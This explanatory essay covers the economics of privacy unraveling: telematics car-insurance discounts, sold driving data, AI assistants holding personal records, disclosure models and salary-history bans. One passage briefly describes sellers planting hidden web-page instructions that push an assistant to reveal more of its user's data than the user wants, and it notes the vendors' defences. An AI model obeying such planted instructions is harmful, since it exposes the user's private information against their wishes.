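A discount for monitored drivers is a real discount as long as it isn't funded by raising premiums for drivers who refuse monitoring. In the study, some of the money came from accidents that careful driving prevented, and some came from rivals that lost their safer customers. Per driver in the market per year, the programme raised the insurer's profit by $7.90, lowered its rivals' profits by $6.20 and made drivers better off by $11.60. These figures assume that neither the insurer nor its rivals changed their prices for unmonitored drivers.

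Customers cannot easily tell which kind of discount they are being offered, because premiums also rise for other reasons. JD Power's *Rate Pressure, Customer Retention and Digital Engagement Top Insurance Industry Challenges* describes five years of repeated increases across the American market. A customer who refuses monitoring and then gets a higher bill cannot see whether safer drivers leaving the unmonitored group caused any of the increase.

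Some insurers also charge monitored drivers more for a poor score. This gives risky drivers a reason to refuse monitoring, whereas a surcharge for refusing gives them a reason to accept it. MoneyGeek's *Your Car Has Been Selling Your Driving Data to Insurers* lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers among the companies that reserve the right to raise rates for a poor score, while State Farm, Nationwide and others advertise discounts only. But a driver who loses a discount at renewal also pays more. In late 2025, Maryland's regulator proposed treating the two alike by requiring insurers to send a notice of premium increase when they remove a monitoring discount. The Consumer Federation of America's *Clarification of Requirements for Insurers’ Use of Telematics Programs* (2025), a comment on the proposal, supported this because many insurers give new participants a discount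 and later withdraw it.

### If rivals could see the scores

The insurer in the study did not share its monitoring data with competitors. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule forcing it to share the scores, and compared the result with the actual prices and with the most profitable ones.

| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
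| Surcharge for refusing | 0 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Monitored share of all drivers in the market | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Drivers' gain per year, compared with actual prices | | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Total gain per year, compared with actual prices | | $8.40 | $2.90 |

(The text of the study gives the surcharge under sharing as 0.8%, which does not affect the argument.)

An insurer that pays drivers to accept monitoring recovers the money later by charging safe drivers a little more than they cost to insure. If rivals know the drivers' monitoring scores, they can undercut the insurer at renewal without having paid for the data. The insurer then cuts its joining discount, so fewer drivers accept monitoring. Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing the data with rivals would hurt drivers. They suggest a rule like a patent, which would give the insurer exclusive use of the data for a short time and then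 require it to share.

The conclusion about sharing depends on which prices it is compared with. Sharing does worse than the most profitable prices but slightly better than the prices the insurer actually charged. The simulation also lets rivals compete only for monitored drivers, so it cannot show whether they would start charging unmonitored drivers more. If they did, drivers who refuse monitoring could no longer escape a surcharge by switching insurers, which is what made the surcharge so unprofitable, and the pressure to accept monitoring could grow.

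### Take-up since the study

Participation has grown slowly, with no clear sign that it will become universal. In Maryland it rose from 9.5% of policies in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022 and 13.2% in 2023. Nationally, J.D. Power (2022) put it at 16% of customers, twice the 2016 share. The company's later figures instead measure the share of insurers offering monitoring to shoppers, which fell from 22% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, then rose to 17% in 2025.

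The results for drivers already enrolled may not persuade others to join. The Maryland Insurance Administration found that in 2023 the monitoring score lowered the premium at renewal for 31% of enrolled policies, raised it for 24% and left 45% unchanged. The regulator read this as a 31% chance of saving money. That is probably too pessimistic, because the figures leave out discounts for joining, which Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* puts at 10% or 15%, and some of the unchanged policies had not yet come up for renewal.

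When only some drivers on a policy accept monitoring, most of the Maryland insurers give the others a neutral score and average it with the monitored drivers' scores. This is deliberate pooling, because the insurers don't treat the lack of monitoring as evidence of how someone drives.

The pressure to accept monitoring is greatest on drivers with no track record. The Irish Times' *Monitored driving can knock thousands off motor insurance costs* (2026) describes monitoring as especially useful for young drivers, first-time drivers and people new to Ireland, who often face very high premiums. Jin and Vasserman found that hidden differences in risk were largest among new drivers. Like new freelancers, these drivers have little other evidence to offer, so the safe ones gain more by accepting. For someone who cannot otherwise afford to drive, the discount may come close to making monitoring mandatory,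 even if the insurer infers nothing from a refusal.

### Scores from phones and driver-assistance systems

The plug-in device of 2012 recorded little more than how, when and how far a car moved. The programmes in Maryland's survey can also collect data on phone handling, screen use, seatbelt use, unsafe following distances and the moments when a car's autopilot shuts itself off. Some of this data comes from driver-assistance systems, which use cameras and other sensors to monitor the road. All 16 insurers with programmes said software handles the data automatically, but only nine had written rules governing the algorithms or AI involved.

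A richer record could separate safe drivers from risky ones more accurately, which would strengthen unraveling. It can also introduce new errors, since an app may mistake a passenger for the driver, and customers often have only a few days to correct the mistake. JD Power found that phone apps are the most common way to collect the data but have the lowest satisfaction score, at 628 out of 1,000, compared with 703 for systems built into the car. Jin and Vasserman found that uncertainty about their driving score had little effect on which drivers accepted monitoring, because drivers were not very averse to financial risk. More intrusive tracking could matter more, because drivers would give up more privacy by sharing their data.

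### Insurers that take only monitored drivers

A few insurers, including Root and Metromile, have required monitoring of every customer, according to Consumers' Checkbook. This is a weak form of bargaining power, because a driver who objects can buy insurance elsewhere. It affects other drivers indirectly if these companies attract the safest customers, because other insurers are then left with a riskier group and have to raise their prices, as in the example with three kinds of driver.

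That would change if most insurers did the same. Every state in Jin and Vasserman's study requires drivers to have liability insurance, so a driver who could not get insured without monitoring would have to accept it or stop driving. Maryland generally forbids insurers to make monitoring a condition of cover. California goes further and bars them from using driving data to set rates. As a result, it is the only state where Progressive does not offer its monitoring programme, according to the company's annual filing for 2025 (*Form 10-K*).

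### Driving data sold without clear consent

Hill (2024) reported that privacy-minded customers had been reluctant to enrol in driver monitoring, so insurers turned to data that drivers were already producing. Carmakers and phone apps collected this data, and data brokers sold it on.

General Motors was the clearest case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company used a misleading enrolment process and recorded some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds. MoneyGeek describes one driver's file at the broker LexisNexis that ran to 258 pages and covered 640 trips. An FTC order of January 2026 bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it to get drivers' express consent for 20 years. In May, California announced a $12.75 million settlement with the company, subject to court approval. The state said GM had earned about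 $20 million nationwide from selling drivers' data, which is more than the settlement. Texas sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025, alleging that they paid the makers of popular apps to include hidden tracking software and gathered data on more than 45 million Americans.

These practices are the reverse of unraveling. An insurer that can buy a driver's record doesn't need to infer anything from the driver's silence or offer a discount for disclosure. Entrepreneur's *Your Car Might Be a Snitch* describes the case of Philip Siefke, whose Toyota reported a hard stop to Progressive within a day. When Siefke complained, he learned for the first time that he was considered to have agreed to this. His monthly premium later rose from under $300 to over $400.

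Such sales also give drivers less reason to refuse an insurer's app. If the insurer may get the same information from the car, refusing protects less privacy and still forfeits the discount. The orders against GM bind only GM, but Maryland, Oregon and Virginia now ban the sale of precise location data, and Verisk, another large broker, has stopped selling driving scores. LexisNexis still markets an exchange that connects carmakers and apps with insurers.

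## Personal data and AI assistants

A driving monitor records one activity, but an AI assistant connected to someone's email, calendar and accounts can build up a record of much of their life. People give it this access mainly because it makes the assistant more useful, so those who refuse are at a disadvantage even if nobody thinks worse of them. The disadvantage could grow if landlords, lenders or insurers asked to see the record. Refusing also protects people less when data from their friends and relatives reveals the same facts.

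### What people hand over

OpenAI's dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. OpenAI announced them on September 29, 2026, in *Introducing dots* and explains how they work in *Getting started with your dot*. Each dot has its own computer, starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, and works through the apps the user connects. The user decides what the dot may do without asking and can pause it at any time.

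OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of household tasks. A dot can catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill or watch for apartments within the user's budget. It can also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and request a refund once the user approves. Each task requires information about the user's bills, purchases or budget.

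Dots can now also sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. One approval can therefore give it access for some time.

Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, on September 8. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Muse is "most useful" when people connect it to their email and to other systems such as their car or home. It can also connect to Instagram and Facebook. Each user gets a separate computer in the cloud, which stores their data and passwords and sends out limited data to run the model and monitor the service. This helps keep each user's data separate, but it does not determine whether the company may use the data for training or advertising.

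According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may train its models on conversations from personal plans unless the user switches this off. By default, it does not train on conversations from business, education and healthcare workspaces. So if someone describes their symptoms in an ordinary chat on a personal plan, OpenAI may train on them by default, but not if a doctor types the same words in a healthcare workspace. OpenAI also says it works to remove personal identifiers from training data "wherever possible".

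| Choice | Default | What someone loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Letting OpenAI train on ChatGPT conversations | On for the Free, Plus and Pro plans; off for business, education and healthcare workspaces | None of their chat history |
| Keeping a conversation in ChatGPT's history | On, unless the user picks a temporary chat | The saved conversation and any memory ChatGPT would have formed from it |
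| Connecting an app to a dot | Off until the user connects it | Any task that depends on the app |
| Connecting email to Muse | Off until the user connects it | Any task that depends on email |

Switching off training in ChatGPT does not stop every use of a user's data. OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, and on sessions in a special-access programme for cybersecurity work. Memory has its own setting, as does ad personalization in places where ChatGPT carries ads. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the chat is deleted.

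### Losing a service without arousing suspicion

People lose little by refusing to let OpenAI train on their chats, beyond the effort of finding the switch, but they can lose much more by refusing to connect an app. Someone who doesn't share their purchase history with a dot may miss the $300 refund on the television, even though neither OpenAI nor the shop has inferred anything from the refusal.

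This loss is unavoidable, because a dot cannot track the price of a purchase it does not know about. No law can change that, but a law against retaliation could forbid a company from withholding an unrelated feature from people who refuse to let it train on their data.

The loss can also build up over time. Because a dot starts from ChatGPT's memory, it has less information about someone who has always used temporary chats. Other people's choices may matter too. If most renters' assistants applied within minutes of a listing, someone searching by hand might always be too late. As in unraveling, that person would be worse off because others had accepted the technology, but the landlord would not need to suspect them of anything.

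### Why control over data may not protect it

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applied the theory of unraveling to personal data long before these assistants existed. Peppet, a law professor, began with how lenders, insurers and employers distinguish between applicants. For about 150 years they had increasingly relied on information they gathered themselves, such as credit reports. Checking what an applicant volunteered was expensive because somebody had to call references or look up records.

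Peppet expected digital records to make it easy to verify what people say about themselves. A borrower who earns $100,000 could let the lender confirm the figure by querying the employer's computer. Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus" that combined such records with data from health and driving monitors, bank accounts, tax returns and court files, which its owner could share with a click. Many people would have good reasons to share it. Peppet cites research that found serious errors in a quarter of credit reports, and a borrower misjudged because of such an error could give the lender better evidence.

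Once sharing records becomes easy and routine, a lender may presume that anyone who refuses has something to hide, and unraveling begins. Peppet concludes that giving people control over their data, the remedy most privacy scholars favoured, does not prevent this. Even when only the borrower can unlock the records, the lender will ask for access.

One of Peppet's examples is a company that was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico. The city would require convicted criminals to enrol first, and the company expected others to volunteer for the convenience. An executive predicted that everyone would eventually join because opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part. This was a sales forecast, and Peppet gives no evidence that it came true.

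Peppet also considered what might stop the process. Before American law required nutrition labels, only makers of low-fat salad dressing labelled their products, so shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Social norms can also discourage disclosure. In a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made admission test scores optional, women and African Americans more often withheld scores that were reasonably good. The researchers suggested that these groups might share a norm against a test they considered unfair.

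Peppet doubted that such limits would preserve much privacy, since insurers are more sophisticated than shoppers and norms rarely protect information that is worth money. Car insurance, the article's opening example, has so far eroded privacy less than this suggests, because most drivers still decline monitoring. Peppet's comparison of firms with consumers has held up better. Firms are expert at interpreting a customer's silence, but customers may not be good enough at this to force a silent firm to disclose. AI developers have likewise left much unpublished without any clear penalty from their customers.

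### An assistant's record as evidence

When Peppet wrote, some tenants and job applicants were already volunteering verified records through MyBackgroundCheck.com, which let them show landlords and employers their criminal record, eviction history or drug test results. Applying the argument to AI assistants extrapolates from cases like this. Such disclosure is already partly possible, because OpenAI lets people on personal plans request a copy of their ChatGPT data. A landlord could ask to see spending plans in it, an insurer could look for questions about health, and an employer could check how an applicant had done earlier work.

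Such a record may reveal more than the receiver needs. Grimmelmann argues in *Big Data's Other Privacy Problem* that data about people mostly reveals what they did, while a log of their searches reveals what they were thinking. The article describes how reporters at Bloomberg News could see when clients used the company's financial terminals. One reporter, without seeing any searches, noticed that a Goldman Sachs partner had not logged in lately and asked the bank whether the partner had left.

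Chats with an assistant are also ambiguous evidence. Someone who asks about chest pain may be ill, but may also be worried about a parent or writing a novel. Healthy people would therefore have reason to withhold their chats too, so an insurer would have less reason to assume the worst about anyone who refuses to share them.

A chat history is also weaker proof than an employer's confirmation of a salary, because it leaves out temporary chats. An applicant could use those for questions that might worry an insurer and show the rest. The insurer, like Jiang's hedge fund investors, could not tell what was missing. A landlord who wants to know about spending would learn more from bank records. Assistants may add to the pressure to disclose mainly by making such records quick to fetch and send.

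People who refuse to disclose their assistant records have some protection as long as many others have no record to disclose. In Dye's model, suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that 64% of applicants have no record. A receiver then values applicants who disclose nothing at 44, slightly below the overall average of 50. If assistants spread until only 4% have no record, that value falls to 17. An applicant who has never used an assistant would then be treated much worse, even though their own behavior hadn't changed.

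Peppet thought this kind of uncertainty wouldn't help much, because an insurer knows that you know how much junk food you eat. But the insurer may not know whether you have a verified record of it.

### When other people's data reveals the same thing

An inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to let an AI agent read them. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent reads the user's email and calendar.

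Data can also expose people it never mentions. *Too Much Data*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, presents one of several models of this problem. In these models, as Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) summarize them in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, one person's data helps predict another's, but people ignore this effect when they decide whether to share, so they share too much.

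Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are friends who each value the privacy of their habits at $10, while a company would gain only $6 from knowing each person's habits. If their habits were unrelated, no sale would make sense. But the correlation between any two friends' habits is 0.8, so complete data on one friend removes 64% (0.8 squared) of the uncertainty about another. Assume that each person's loss of privacy is proportional to the uncertainty removed.

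The company pays Ana $10, which covers her own loss. From her data it can also work out 64% of what it wanted to know about Ben, so he has only $3.60 worth of privacy left and will sell it for that. Ana's and Ben's data together remove 71% of the uncertainty about Cleo, who settles for about $2.90. The company has spent $16.50 on information worth $18 to it. The friends have lost privacy they valued at $30, so after the payments they are $13.50 worse off.

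In this example, once Ana and Ben have sold their data, the company already knows most of what it wanted to know about Cleo. It would think no worse of Cleo for refusing to sell, but refusing now protects Cleo less, so Cleo will accept a smaller reward. Cleo would have turned down a free service worth $5 in exchange for the data before Ana and Ben sold theirs, but would accept it afterward.

Individual consent does not solve this problem, because Ana considers only her own loss when she consents. The three friends would be better off if they all refused, much as workers would be if they could vote to forbid monitoring. The effect also depends on how similar people are. Friends' shopping may predict someone's income fairly well, but friends' data is unlikely to reveal a rare illness unless that person has written to them about it.

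A wrong prediction can also put pressure on people to disclose. If a lender judges Ben by his friends and they are bad at repaying loans, Ben may have to share his own records to show that he is different. People who still refuse to share theirs then look worse, as Peppet predicted.

### How revealing a range can help a buyer

Ali and colleagues' own results are more hopeful. They study what happens when sellers can set a different price for each customer and customers control what sellers learn. The outcome depends on whether customers can choose to reveal only part of the truth. One of the colleagues, Vasserman, also co-wrote the study of car insurance.

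In a simple example, a single seller has a product that costs nothing to make, and customers value it at anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread. If the seller knows nothing about individual customers, it earns the most by charging everyone $50, and half of them buy. Averaged over all customers, including those who don't buy, the seller earns $25 per customer and each customer gains $12.50.

Ali and colleagues show that no buyer does better than before when the only choices are to prove their exact value or stay silent, as with a setting that allows all tracking or none. A buyer who proves a value of $70 is charged $70 and gains nothing. Everyone who values the product above the price for silent buyers therefore stays silent, so the seller has no reason to charge that group less than $50. Buyers can also end up worse off. If the seller assumes that any silent buyer would pay $100, all buyers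 may disclose, and the seller takes the entire gain.

Now suppose buyers can prove that their value lies within a range. Those with values above $50 prove only that their value is between $50 and $100, those with values between $25 and $50 prove that range, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one above. For the top group, the seller's best price is $50. Raising it to $60 would lose a fifth of the group and cut average revenue per member to $48. In every other group, too, the best price is the lowest value in the range.

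Everyone then buys. The average buyer gains about $16.70 and the seller earns about $33.30. Buyers above $50 pay the same as before, while almost all the others are better off because the old price was too high for them.

The groups do not unravel, because the buyer at the bottom of each group has no reason to leave. In the top group, that buyer values the product at $50 and pays $50, the same price they would pay after proving the exact figure. Buyers cannot join a lower group, because they cannot prove a false range. If a buyer discloses some other range, such as $50 to $60, the seller assumes the buyer's value is at the top of it and charges $60.

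Insurance works differently because a customer's characteristics affect what the insurer pays out. If competing insurers charge a group of drivers its average cost, the safest driver in it saves money by proving their own exact cost, and the group starts to unravel. The result therefore fits shopping better than the insurance and credit markets that worried Peppet. Ali and colleagues cite work by Pram on when ranges can still help buyers in single-seller markets of this kind.

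Whether rental applicants come under pressure to reveal their exact income can depend on how the landlord chooses a tenant. If the landlord accepts anyone who earns at least three times the rent, an applicant can prove just that and would gain nothing by revealing more. But if ten such people want the same apartment and the landlord picks whoever looks safest, the highest earner has a reason to show an exact income, and the others come under pressure to do the same.

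### When sellers compete

Competition between sellers can make even all-or-nothing disclosure useful. Ali and colleagues' example has two sellers at opposite ends of a line. Suppose the line is a two-mile street with a shop at each end, buyers live evenly along it, and each mile of travel costs a buyer $10. Distance can also stand for how much a buyer prefers one brand to another. The shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. If neither shop knows where anyone lives, both charge $20.

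A buyer who lives a quarter of a mile from the east shop then spends $22.50, including travel. Suppose this buyer proves their address to the west shop but not to the east one. The west shop cuts its price to zero, so buying there would cost only the $17.50 in travel. The east shop infers from the buyer's silence that the buyer lives within half a mile of it, but it also knows about the west shop's offer. Its best price is $10, which is low enough to keep even a customer who lives half a mile away. The buyer now spends $12.50, including travel.

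Buyers nearer the middle show their address to both shops. Someone 0.8 miles from the east shop and 1.2 miles from the west one spends $12 instead of $28, because each shop knows that this buyer could easily go to the other.

The east shop correctly infers from the first buyer's silence that the buyer prefers to shop there, which counts against the buyer. The buyer still gains because the west shop has made such a low offer. If the east shop also learned the address, it would charge $15, and the buyer would spend $17.50. To get the best deal, buyers must be able to tell only one seller their address, which they could not do if a data broker sold it to both.

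The two shops compete for each buyer, but the ten renters compete for one landlord, so the landlord benefits from what the renters reveal.

### Whether an assistant could enforce the limits

Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could prove that someone's income, age or address falls within a range without passing on the exact details. An AI assistant could do this, since it can deal with many sellers and track what it has told each one. A developer with millions of users could also have all their assistants use the same ranges. This coordination matters because buyers have to settle on the same ranges together, and the same market has other stable outcomes in which nobody discloses or everybody does.

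OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot (an AI assistant) acts. A user applying to rent a home might write a rule against revealing their exact income, so that the dot shares only a range. The landlord would want proof of that range, so a bank or employer would have to certify it. The landlord could still insist on the exact figure, and the rule would not help an applicant who has no other housing option.

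Sellers might also try to trick the assistant with hidden instructions in a web page that tell it to reveal more than its user wants. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. Meta routes all of Muse's outside contact through a separate program that the agent cannot override. Sheasha writes that Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful attack of this kind affecting one user. A program that checks outgoing messages could probably catch an exact salary, but it would have more trouble catching a series of searches that let a seller work out the user's budget.

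The developer's interests may also conflict with the user's, since a company that earns money from advertisers or takes a share of each sale may gain when its users pay more. Users could demand a log of everything the assistant disclosed. But Grimmelmann warns that logs kept to prevent the misuse of data are themselves sensitive, so someone has to watch the auditors who read them. A log that only the user can read avoids this problem, but the user then has to check it and may not know which disclosures raised the price.

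## Salary history bans: the question is forbidden, the answer is not

Many American states and cities forbid employers to ask job applicants what they earned before. If one employer underpays someone and the next bases its offer on that salary, the underpayment carries over to the new job. GovDocs lists 19 states with such laws for private employers, including Virginia, whose ban took effect on July 1, 2026.

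Most salary history bans are ask bans, which stop employers from requesting an applicant's salary history but let the applicant volunteer it. A use ban also forbids employers to act on that history, even if the applicant volunteers it. Unraveling can still begin under an ask ban, because well-paid applicants can disclose their salaries.

### Who answers when nobody asks

In November 2019, Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed 504 Americans aged 22 to 55 who had jobs or were looking for one, and asked what each would do in several hypothetical job applications (*Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?*, 2020).

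| What the applicant would do | The employer asks | The law forbids asking | Asking is legal, but the employer doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the true salary | 58% | 14% | 16% |
| State a higher figure | 22% | 10% | 9% |
| State a lower figure | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Give no figure | 17% | 75% | 73% |

Going by these answers, an ask ban cuts disclosure from 83% of applicants to 25%. The law itself adds almost nothing, since applicants disclose about as rarely when an employer chooses not to ask. Agan and colleagues sort workers into those who always disclose (25%), those who disclose only if asked (58%) and those who never do (17%). An ask ban changes the behaviour of those who disclose only if asked.

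Nearly half of the people who would volunteer their salary under a ban would give a false figure. An employer can check the figure against a pay slip, but only 4% of workers thought employers always do, and 24% thought they never do. A volunteered salary is therefore a weaker signal than the verifiable disclosures in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

In this survey, 30% of men and 19% of women were in the group that always discloses. Pay made less difference, with 27% of people earning under $32,000 and 28% of those earning over $68,000 in that group. *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2024) added a second survey from May 2021, for a total of 1,006 people. In the larger sample, the figures for the same two pay groups were 24% and 38%. The figures for men and women were 34% and 22%, and the gap hardly shrank when the researchers compared men and women with similar pay, education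 and occupations. Discomfort may be part of the reason, since 54% of women and 48% of men agreed that they were fundamentally uncomfortable answering the question.

### How many follow when others disclose

The surveys also measured how disclosure by some applicants leads others to disclose, which is what drives unraveling. People said how many other applicants would have to disclose before they did, first if the employer would view their salary favourably compared with other applicants', and then if it would view it unfavourably. The last column of the table combines the two answers, weighting them by the researchers' estimate that 53% of workers believe they are paid better than similar workers.

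| Share of other applicants disclosing | Would disclose a favourable salary | Would disclose an unfavourable salary | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| 25% | 51% | 17% | 35% |
| 50% | 65% | 26% | 47% |
| 75% | 75% | 39% | 58% |
| 90% or more | 86% | 64% | 76% |

The chain starts with the 20% who would disclose even if no one else did. The next group is waiting for 10% to disclose, so it joins them and the share disclosing rises to 31%. That exceeds the 25% that another group is waiting for, and the share rises to 35%. The next group is waiting for 50%, so the chain stops there.

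The chain would also run in reverse. If everyone disclosed at first, the quarter of workers who never want to would stop, then those who would disclose only if at least 90% of applicants did, then those who need 75%, and so on until disclosure fell to 35%. The 2019 answers alone are less reassuring. They give a chain that stops at about 40%, but if half of applicants were already disclosing, about 54% would want to, so if something pushed disclosure above half, it would stay there.

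More than a third of workers would hide an unfavourable salary even if every other applicant disclosed. Employers would then have good reason to assume the worst about them. Agan and colleagues cannot tell whether these workers fail to foresee that assumption or dislike disclosing enough to accept it.

Banning employers from asking about past salaries slows the chain of disclosure in two ways. The average worker would answer the question if 53% of other applicants were answering it, but would volunteer a salary only if 64% were volunteering theirs. Workers also expect fewer applicants to disclose without being asked. They guess that 53% answer when asked and 30% volunteer.

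But norms may be shifting. Between the two surveys, the share of workers who always disclose rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share who wait to be asked, the group an ask ban protects, fell by 11. The share who never disclose may also have risen slightly. Agan and colleagues do not attribute these changes to the bans, and they could hardly have detected an effect, because only two states changed their laws between the surveys.

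### What recruiters infer from silence

Surveys of applicants cannot show how employers treat those who don't disclose their salary history. In *Salary History and Employer Demand* (2023), Agan, Cowgill and Gee posed as a company and hired 256 professional recruiters, at their normal rates, to assess 2,048 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters did not know that the company and the candidates were invented.

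Each recruiter received eight applications. The researchers randomly varied whether the form asked for current salary, how many of the candidates disclosed it (none, half or all), and how high the disclosed salaries were. Recruiters said whom they would call back, what salary they would offer and the most the company should be willing to pay. They also estimated what rival employers would offer.

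| Candidates who disclosed | Average offer, compared with similar silent candidates |
|---|---|
| All | $7,300 higher |
| Men | $10,800 higher |
| Women | $3,900 higher |
| Those paid near the 25th percentile at their current firm | about the same |
| Those paid near the 75th percentile | $11,800 higher |
| On forms that asked for salary | $8,100 higher |
| On forms that did not ask | $6,400 higher |

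Disclosure was assigned at random, so the silent candidates were no worse than the others. The $7,300, about 7% of the average offer, is therefore a direct estimate of the penalty for silence. Recruiters treated silent candidates as if their pay were in the lower part of their firm's range, but well above the bottom.

The last two rows matter most for an ask ban. Silence cost candidates a good deal even when nobody had asked them anything, and the difference between the two kinds of form could easily be chance. (More recruiters dropped out when the form had no salary question or when all the candidates were silent, which makes this comparison a little less secure.)

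The penalty also looks too harsh for a world with bans. Silent applicants would average the 25th percentile of pay if the best-paid half disclosed, but the surveys suggest that only about 28% volunteer. Even if those were the best-paid 28%, the rest would average the 36th percentile. The surveys also found no link between volunteering and being well paid compared with colleagues at the same firm, although workers may not know their colleagues' pay well. These professionals were probably too skeptical of silence, unlike the students in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, who were not skeptical enough.

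Recruiters did not assume the worst about silent candidates, who got callbacks about as often as the others (64% compared with 63%). The drawback of disclosing a high salary helps explain this. A high salary suggests that a candidate is good, but also that rivals will bid for them. Among candidates who disclosed more than $70,000, each extra $10,000 lowered the chance of a callback by about 4 percentage points. Some silent candidates may therefore be hiding a salary that is too high rather than too low, and recruiters cannot be sure which.

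### Why pay can change although many still disclose

Since over half of workers disclose their salary only when asked, a ban hides many salaries even if everyone who volunteers theirs continues to do so. It is harder to predict who gains. The 2020 survey paper includes a simple model in which employers learn something from a worker's choice to disclose, regardless of the salary. Suppose workers who always disclose are worth $60,000 to an employer, those who disclose only when asked are worth $50,000, and those who never disclose are worth $30,000.

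| Type of worker | Share of workers | Pay if employers ask | Pay under an ask ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always discloses | 25% | $53,000 | $60,000 |
| Discloses only if asked | 58% | $53,000 | $45,500 |
| Never discloses | 17% | $30,000 | $45,500 |

Average pay stays at $49,100. The ban raises pay for volunteers, who can now stand out, and for people who never disclose, who can now hide among those who simply weren't asked. Pay falls for the middle group, who disclose only when asked. That group includes 63% of women and 54% of men. If employers draw the same conclusions about both sexes, the ban widens the gap between men's and women's average pay in this example from about $500 to $1,600.

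Salary amounts work in the other direction. Recruiters raised their offers by 68 cents for each extra dollar of past salary that a candidate disclosed, so a $10,000 gap in past pay between two candidates who disclosed became a gap of about $6,800 in their offers. That gap disappears when neither candidate discloses. Bessen et al. (2024) suggest that withholding past salary may also help workers bargain, because an employer who knows it can better guess the lowest offer an applicant would accept.

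Agan and colleagues simulated a ban's net effect by combining the recruiters' decisions with the survey answers. The ratio of women's offers to men's rose from 91% to 97%, mostly because men's offers fell by about $8,300 on average. Women's offers did not rise. Many men who would have answered a question stayed silent under the ban, and recruiters penalize silent men more than silent women, so part of the narrower gap comes from adverse inference. The simulation does not account for changes in how employers search or where applicants apply.

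Studies of actual bans have found conflicting effects on pay. Most compare how pay changed in places that adopted a ban with how it changed elsewhere over the same period. Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, did this for the first statewide bans, and also compared those states with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble them. In a 2024 review, Agan and colleagues report that several studies found a narrower pay gap between men and women, though Hansen and McNichols's result was not always statistically significant. They also report that a study by Davis, Ouimet and Wang found a wider gap. Studies also differ on whether pay rose or fell overall. States sometimes passed other equal-pay measures along with their bans, which makes the effects hard to separate.

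An experiment by Barach and Horton avoids that problem, but in a narrower setting. They hid applicants' past pay from some employers in an online labour market. According to Equitable Growth's *Disclosing salary history perpetuates past discrimination*, those employers evaluated more applicants, asked them more questions and hired people with lower past wages. The experiment cannot show what happens when applicants gradually learn to volunteer their past pay.

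### When the employer may not use the answer either

Legislators have drawn the line in different places, as HR Dive's list of these laws shows:

| Place | What employers may do with a volunteered salary |
|---|---|
| New Jersey | Verify it and consider it when setting pay |
| Minnesota, Virginia | Use it to support a higher offer than the first |
| Colorado, Oregon | Not use it to set a new hire's pay |

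HR Dive puts California in the last group, but the law firm Seyfarth's *50 State Equal Pay Reference Guide* (2026) indicates that employers there may rely on a salary offered "voluntarily and without prompting". Applicants can hardly be expected to know which source is right.

A rule like Minnesota's protects applicants who name a low salary, but it leaves well-paid applicants a reason to volunteer theirs and little to lose. A ban on using salary history removes that reason if employers obey it. Compliance is hard to check, because a recruiter who has heard a salary cannot forget it and can justify a higher offer in other ways.

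Colorado also forbids employers to retaliate against applicants who withhold their pay history. Alabama only bars employers from refusing to interview or hire someone for withholding it. In the recruiter experiment, withholding pay history barely affected callbacks but lowered offers by thousands of dollars, so a rule about hiring alone would not prevent most of the harm.

No study appears to have compared the effects of ask bans and use bans on pay. The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Agan and colleagues, in which letting employers ask about past pay after making an initial offer, as some places do, narrowed the gap between men's and women's pay less than a full ban did.

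### What an ask ban would leave open for monitoring records

Suppose a state banned employers from asking applicants for productivity scores from past jobs or for their AI assistant history. If people behaved as they do with salaries, most would keep these records to themselves. But applicants with excellent scores could still attach them, and recruiters could still rate everyone else lower without asking for anything.

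The pressure to disclose could also be stronger than with salaries. A very high salary can put an employer off, whereas a high productivity score suggests a better worker at no obvious extra cost, so fewer top scorers would have a reason to withhold it. A score that an employer can confirm with the company that recorded it is also more convincing than a stated salary, which many applicants would exaggerate. Most people now stay quiet because disclosing takes initiative, but it would take none if software attached the record to each application automatically.

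Employers could also look for substitutes for the information they can't request. Salary history bans generally allow questions about the pay an applicant wants, and 40% of the workers in the 2019 survey had been asked one. An employer barred from requesting old activity logs might instead ask applicants to complete a trial task on a monitored computer.

A ban on asking would not protect people whose employer already records them. Meta could collect its staff's keystrokes without asking because it controlled their laptops. Protecting those workers would require limits on collecting or using the data.

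## Rules that protect the choice not to disclose, and what they cost

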